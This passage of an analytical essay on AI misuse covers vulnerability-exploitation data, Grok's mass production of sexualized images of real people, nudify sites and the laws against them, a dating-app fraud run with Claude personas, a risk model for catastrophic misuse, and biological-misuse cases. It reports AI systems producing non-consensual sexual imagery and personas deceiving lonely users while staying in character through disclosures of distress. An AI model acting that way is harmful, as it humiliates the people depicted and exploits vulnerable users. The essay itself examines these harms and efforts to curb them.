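The median fell from 120 days to 80, but the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication was about 200, much as in earlier years. The median can fall because attackers use fewer very old flaws, even if attacks on newly published ones don't increase.

Attackers also didn't keep up with the increase in discoveries. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had used 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws.

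Google's figures seem much worse. The average time between the release of a fix and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks started before the fix was released. But extreme cases can strongly affect an average. If attackers exploit two flaws 10 and 20 days after the fix and a third 60 days before it, the average is minus ten days, even though two of the three fixes came before the attacks.

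Most of the fall in Google's average also happened before criminals had useful AI. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, judged that AI was still not the direct cause of breaches in 2025. The trend can't be blamed on AI, but it shows that AI could help defenders most by finding flaws before attackers do. Installing updates faster can't stop an attack that comes before the update. The drop in VulnCheck's data from 28.9% to 23.4% is what one would expect if defenders had begun to find flaws first, though the drop is small and covers a short period.

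Garrity concludes that advanced models have so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His data end in June, only three weeks after the public got access to a model of Mythos Preview's class and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported from September. He expects to learn more as such models spread.

The victims of the attack framework that Google found in the fall had not installed fixes that already existed, so finding more flaws would not have protected them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. The median fix in Verizon's data took 14 times as long.

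## Does the lesson of hacking hold for other kinds of AI misuse?

Many organizations got away with installing updates slowly because a typical break-in does limited damage. The victim can restore files from a backup, replace a stolen card or rebuild a server. Attacks are also so common that defenders keep learning from them, as the companies that absorb floods of traffic did after Mirai. Some attacks, such as NotPetya, do far more damage, and a hospital can't make leaked medical records secret again. But most of the harm from hacking has been limited, repairable and frequent enough to learn from, so societies could tolerate a fair number of hackers.

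The comparison with hacking can fail in two ways. Some kinds of misuse are so easy, and seem so minor to the people who commit them, that offenders are not scarce. Others could kill so many people that even one successful offender would be too many.

### Sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Interest surged on December 31, after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million (about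 140 a minute), showed sexualized women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million. Its count included men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its random sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone could put that figure off by about 20% in either direction. Neither estimate shows how many people made the requests, or how many of those pictured had consented.

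MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced about 40 times that many sexualized images in nine days, although a video takes more work to make than a picture.

Almost nothing that kept hackers scarce applied to Grok's users. They needed no skill or trustworthy supplier, and most needed no money mule because they weren't trying to make money. Few booter customers wanted to do serious harm, and the same may be true of Grok's users. But a woman in one of these pictures suffers the same harm whether the person who requested it meant to humiliate her or thought it was a joke.

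Many people also use services built for this purpose. ISD, a research group that studies online abuse, identified 181 websites that turn photos of real people into nudes, some for as little as $1 an image (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some people visit several sites and others only look, but if one visitor in 20 uploaded a photo of a real person, that would be two million people a month. Of the 163 sites that people in Britain could reach, only two checked that users were adults.

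ISD found that users' motives included control, power and public humiliation as well as sexual gratification. Some posted the images publicly to do as much damage as possible.

The harm is also hard to repair because people can copy an image before anyone removes it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still available on X on January 15, a week after the sample period ended. Even when X removed a post, the image stayed online at its direct URL.

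### What the laws achieved

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of learning about them. Britain has outlawed making and sharing them.

Minnesota passed a law against the nudification tools themselves, and Musk challenged it in court. A judge ruled against him in September 2026, finding that his claim of irreparable harm was weak because he had waited almost three months to sue. The technology blog Techdirt objects that the law is too broad because it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person pictured consented.

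The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act received 15 years in prison in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). James Strahler of Ohio had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and had stalked and threatened women he knew, so his sentence doesn't show what someone would get for making a single fake nude. Police first charged him in January 2025, but he kept harassing his victims after his release. The threat of further punishment evidently did not deter him, but the Act was not yet in force and the first charges were only misdemeanors.

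The authorities have also gone after websites:

- San Francisco had sued the operators of 22 nudification services by February 2026, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.
- In June, the US Justice Department seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. A suspect in France faced up to ten years in prison, according to CyberMaterial's *US France seize deepfake sites operators*.
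- In September, New York prosecutors seized 12 sites with images of about 1,200 people (Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).
- In October, the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them (Johnson (2026), in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*).

Nobody has published a measurement of whether these actions reduced the number of images. In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis concluded in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the industry had adapted to two years of earlier lawsuits, regulation and platform bans.

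The best study of the American law is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later after losing a critical service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three other websites that host deepfake pornography. They estimated what would have happened without these two events from activity in other genres of pornography on the same sites. Posts and requests for fake images stayed at or above that estimate, and the researchers found no sign that the sites were taking images down. They conclude that many users knew about the law but were not deterred.

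This is good evidence that abuse moved, but weaker evidence that the total did not fall. Suppose MrDeepfakes had 1,000 posts a week and the other three sites had 4,000. If 400 of the MrDeepfakes posts moved to those sites and the rest stopped, activity on the three sites would rise by 10% while the total fell by 12%. Activity on one site began rising before the House vote, so the two events can't explain all of the increase. The data also end in September 2025, before the first conviction and before the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the duty to remove images in May 2026.

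Limits on access had a more visible effect. On January 8, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The next week, X said Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. People could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website, so the public count overstates the improvement.

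Apple and Google also seem to have acted against nudification apps. ISD easily found such apps in both companies' stores in March 2026, but no longer found them with the same searches in June.

Legal pressure may have contributed to X's decision, because Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Governments could threaten one company much more easily than the many people using its chatbot. Pressuring companies works only if most users depend on a few of them. Many nudification sites take payment through cryptocurrency intermediaries and operate across borders, which makes them harder to pressure than X.

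### Fraud

Fraud has never been short of willing offenders, as the forced-labor scams in Southeast Asia show. AI mainly lets existing criminal groups reach more people.

Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run many of the profiles on them. The apps claimed that everyone on them was human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep talking.

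That is about 169,000 messages a day. A worker who wrote one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so matching that output would take about 350 people working every day. The studio still needed some human workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, to convince users that the apps were genuine. About one profile in four belonged to a real person.

The harm is harder to judge than the reach, because Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income. Most people probably lose far less money buying coins to talk to a fake match than they would in a fake cryptocurrency investment. But some users told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

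Fraud shares some of the features that made it possible to recover from hacking. A victim can't lose more than he owns or can borrow, and banks see enough cases to get better at spotting them. But a victim may never recover from losing a pension, and AI increases how many people this can happen to, even if the number of criminals stays the same.

### The chance of at least one success

Hacking and fraud do damage roughly in proportion to the number of successful attempts. But when a single success could kill a large number of people, the chance that anyone succeeds matters most.

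Suppose *n* people have the means to cause such a disaster, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not cause a disaster is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative *p* of one in a million.

| People with the means | Expected disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
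|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% |

Police would consider ordinary computer crime a solved problem if only ten people out of ten million committed it each year, but the same rate would be intolerable for crimes that each kill very many people.

However, *p* may fall as more people gain access. It combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that he succeeds, and newcomers who rely on AI may be less competent and less determined than experts. Someone who deliberately spends years acquiring a dangerous ability is more likely to use it than someone who has it only because he subscribes to a general-purpose AI system. If *p* were one in 100 million for the newcomers, ten million people would produce a yearly chance of about 10% instead of near certainty, which is still about a hundred times the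 risk from the original 1,000. The risk rises unless *p* falls at least as fast as *n* grows.

People's chances of success may also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI's help is good enough to give each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and a 90% chance that it is useless. The average *p* is one in ten million, so the formula gives a 63% risk. The true risk is only about 10%, because a disaster is almost certain if the help is good enough, and AI causes none if it is useless.

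The value of *p* could also rise, because newcomers skip the professional training that Schneier thinks teaches restraint, and one well-publicized attack could inspire others.

### The case for restraint

Two essays by the writer Gwern argue that very few people, even among terrorists, want to kill as many people as possible. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* notes that terrorists often choose elaborate attacks that fail, when simpler ones would kill more people. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks from 1968 to 2004, only 35% injured anyone. Lack of skill can't fully explain this if easier, deadlier attacks were available. Gwern concludes that either terrorists are incompetent or killing is not their main goal.

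*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* proposes that belonging and status matter most to terrorists. It cites a study of 648 terrorist groups, of which only 4% achieved their strategic demands. Groups also attack rivals with the same political program, turn down generous compromises and carry on after their original grievance has been resolved. This behavior makes more sense if members value the group itself than if they mainly want political results. Such a group has little use for an attack that might kill its own members' families.

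Those who already have the means to do great harm have rarely used them, which also gives some reassurance. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Many biologists presumably know how to do such harm, and almost none have tried. The best-known exception is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them, though he died before he could stand trial.

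Even if a small number of people could have caused a disaster and none did, disasters could be frequent once many more people are able to cause them. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *N* chances, the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 3/*N*. Suppose 10,000 people had the means to cause a biological disaster for 50 years and none did. That is 500,000 person-years, so the rate could be as high as about six in a million per person per year. At that rate, ten million people with the same means would cause about 60 disasters a year, though the true rate may be far lower.

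### The case that someone will always want destruction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people will choose it. Their reasons might include ideology, revenge, extortion, delusions or curiosity. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

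Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons to explain when a few offenders are enough to cause a catastrophe. One is a small nuclear bomb, and the other is a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. Each takes five semi-skilled people a year to make, and the number of people willing and able to attack could be the same in both cases. With the bomb, most cities would probably survive, because each further attack would take a new team another year. With the biological agent, one team would be enough, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

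He also acknowledges that a dangerous ability is much safer when few people have it. If only one in a million people able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful of people to have that ability, but it would be dangerous if the ability spread widely.

Gwern's evidence is mostly about typical terrorists, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on the most extreme person. This difference came up in a forum discussion, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*. One commenter used Gwern's essays to argue that anyone who valued suffering for its own sake would already have found something worse to do than a mass shooting. The original poster replied that one such person among eight billion might be enough, and that there is little historical data because individuals have seldom had the opportunity to destroy so much.

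Another reply cited research finding that mass shooters typically had a violent and traumatic past, were going through a short-term crisis and had ready access to firearms. This supports Amodei's point that a process lasting months protects against many disturbed people, because the crisis may pass before they finish. By the same reasoning, AI that shortened the process to days would remove much of that protection.

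Some groups have also wanted mass destruction and lacked only the ability. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Gwern is probably right that most terrorists don't seek maximum harm, but these two cases show that *p* is not zero.

Bostrom's general remedy is far more preventive policing and global governance, which for the worst technologies would include constant surveillance of everyone. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković would instead try to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. That would lower *p*, but no program could be sure of reaching everyone.

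### Biological misuse so far

There is little public evidence that AI has brought anyone close to a biological attack. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it has added stronger safeguards to the most capable ones.

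Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of research that could contribute to a biological weapon but could also lead to medicines or vaccines. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not say that any of them intended harm. In one case, its safeguards blocked the scientist from using the better models, and the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. When Anthropic banned a platform that resold access to researchers, the operator was back within days.

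Anthropic does not interpret these cases as a sign of an imminent attack. They involve trained people, several of them in state-supported programs, so they are weak evidence of whether AI could make a novice capable. They do show that Anthropic has trouble judging intent, since a request about how a disease evades the immune system may come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon. The company therefore wants to give the most sensitive help only to vetted users.

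Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, an obstacle that hackers don't face. An AI agent can carry out an entire computer intrusion through a command line, but in biology someone still has to get materials and equipment, learn manual skills through practice and work out why experiments fail. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed even though the group had money and trained scientists. AI can explain procedures and help interpret results, which may matter more as models improve. But a model's good answers to written questions don't prove that a novice using it could do the work.

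Governments can also control the physical steps. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, licensing amateurs, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These measures would affect far fewer people than constant surveillance would, and would work even against someone using an open-weight model with no guardrails.

Defenders would have far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes with biological attacks than they do with hacking. Suppose 10,000 computer attacks a year cost $100,000 each, while one biological attack a century costs $100 billion. Both average $1 billion a year. Companies can study this month's computer attacks and prevent some of next month's, but a government may learn that its biological safeguards were inadequate only after the $100 billion loss. It can run drills and study natural outbreaks, but neither fully tests its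 defenses against someone trying to get around them.
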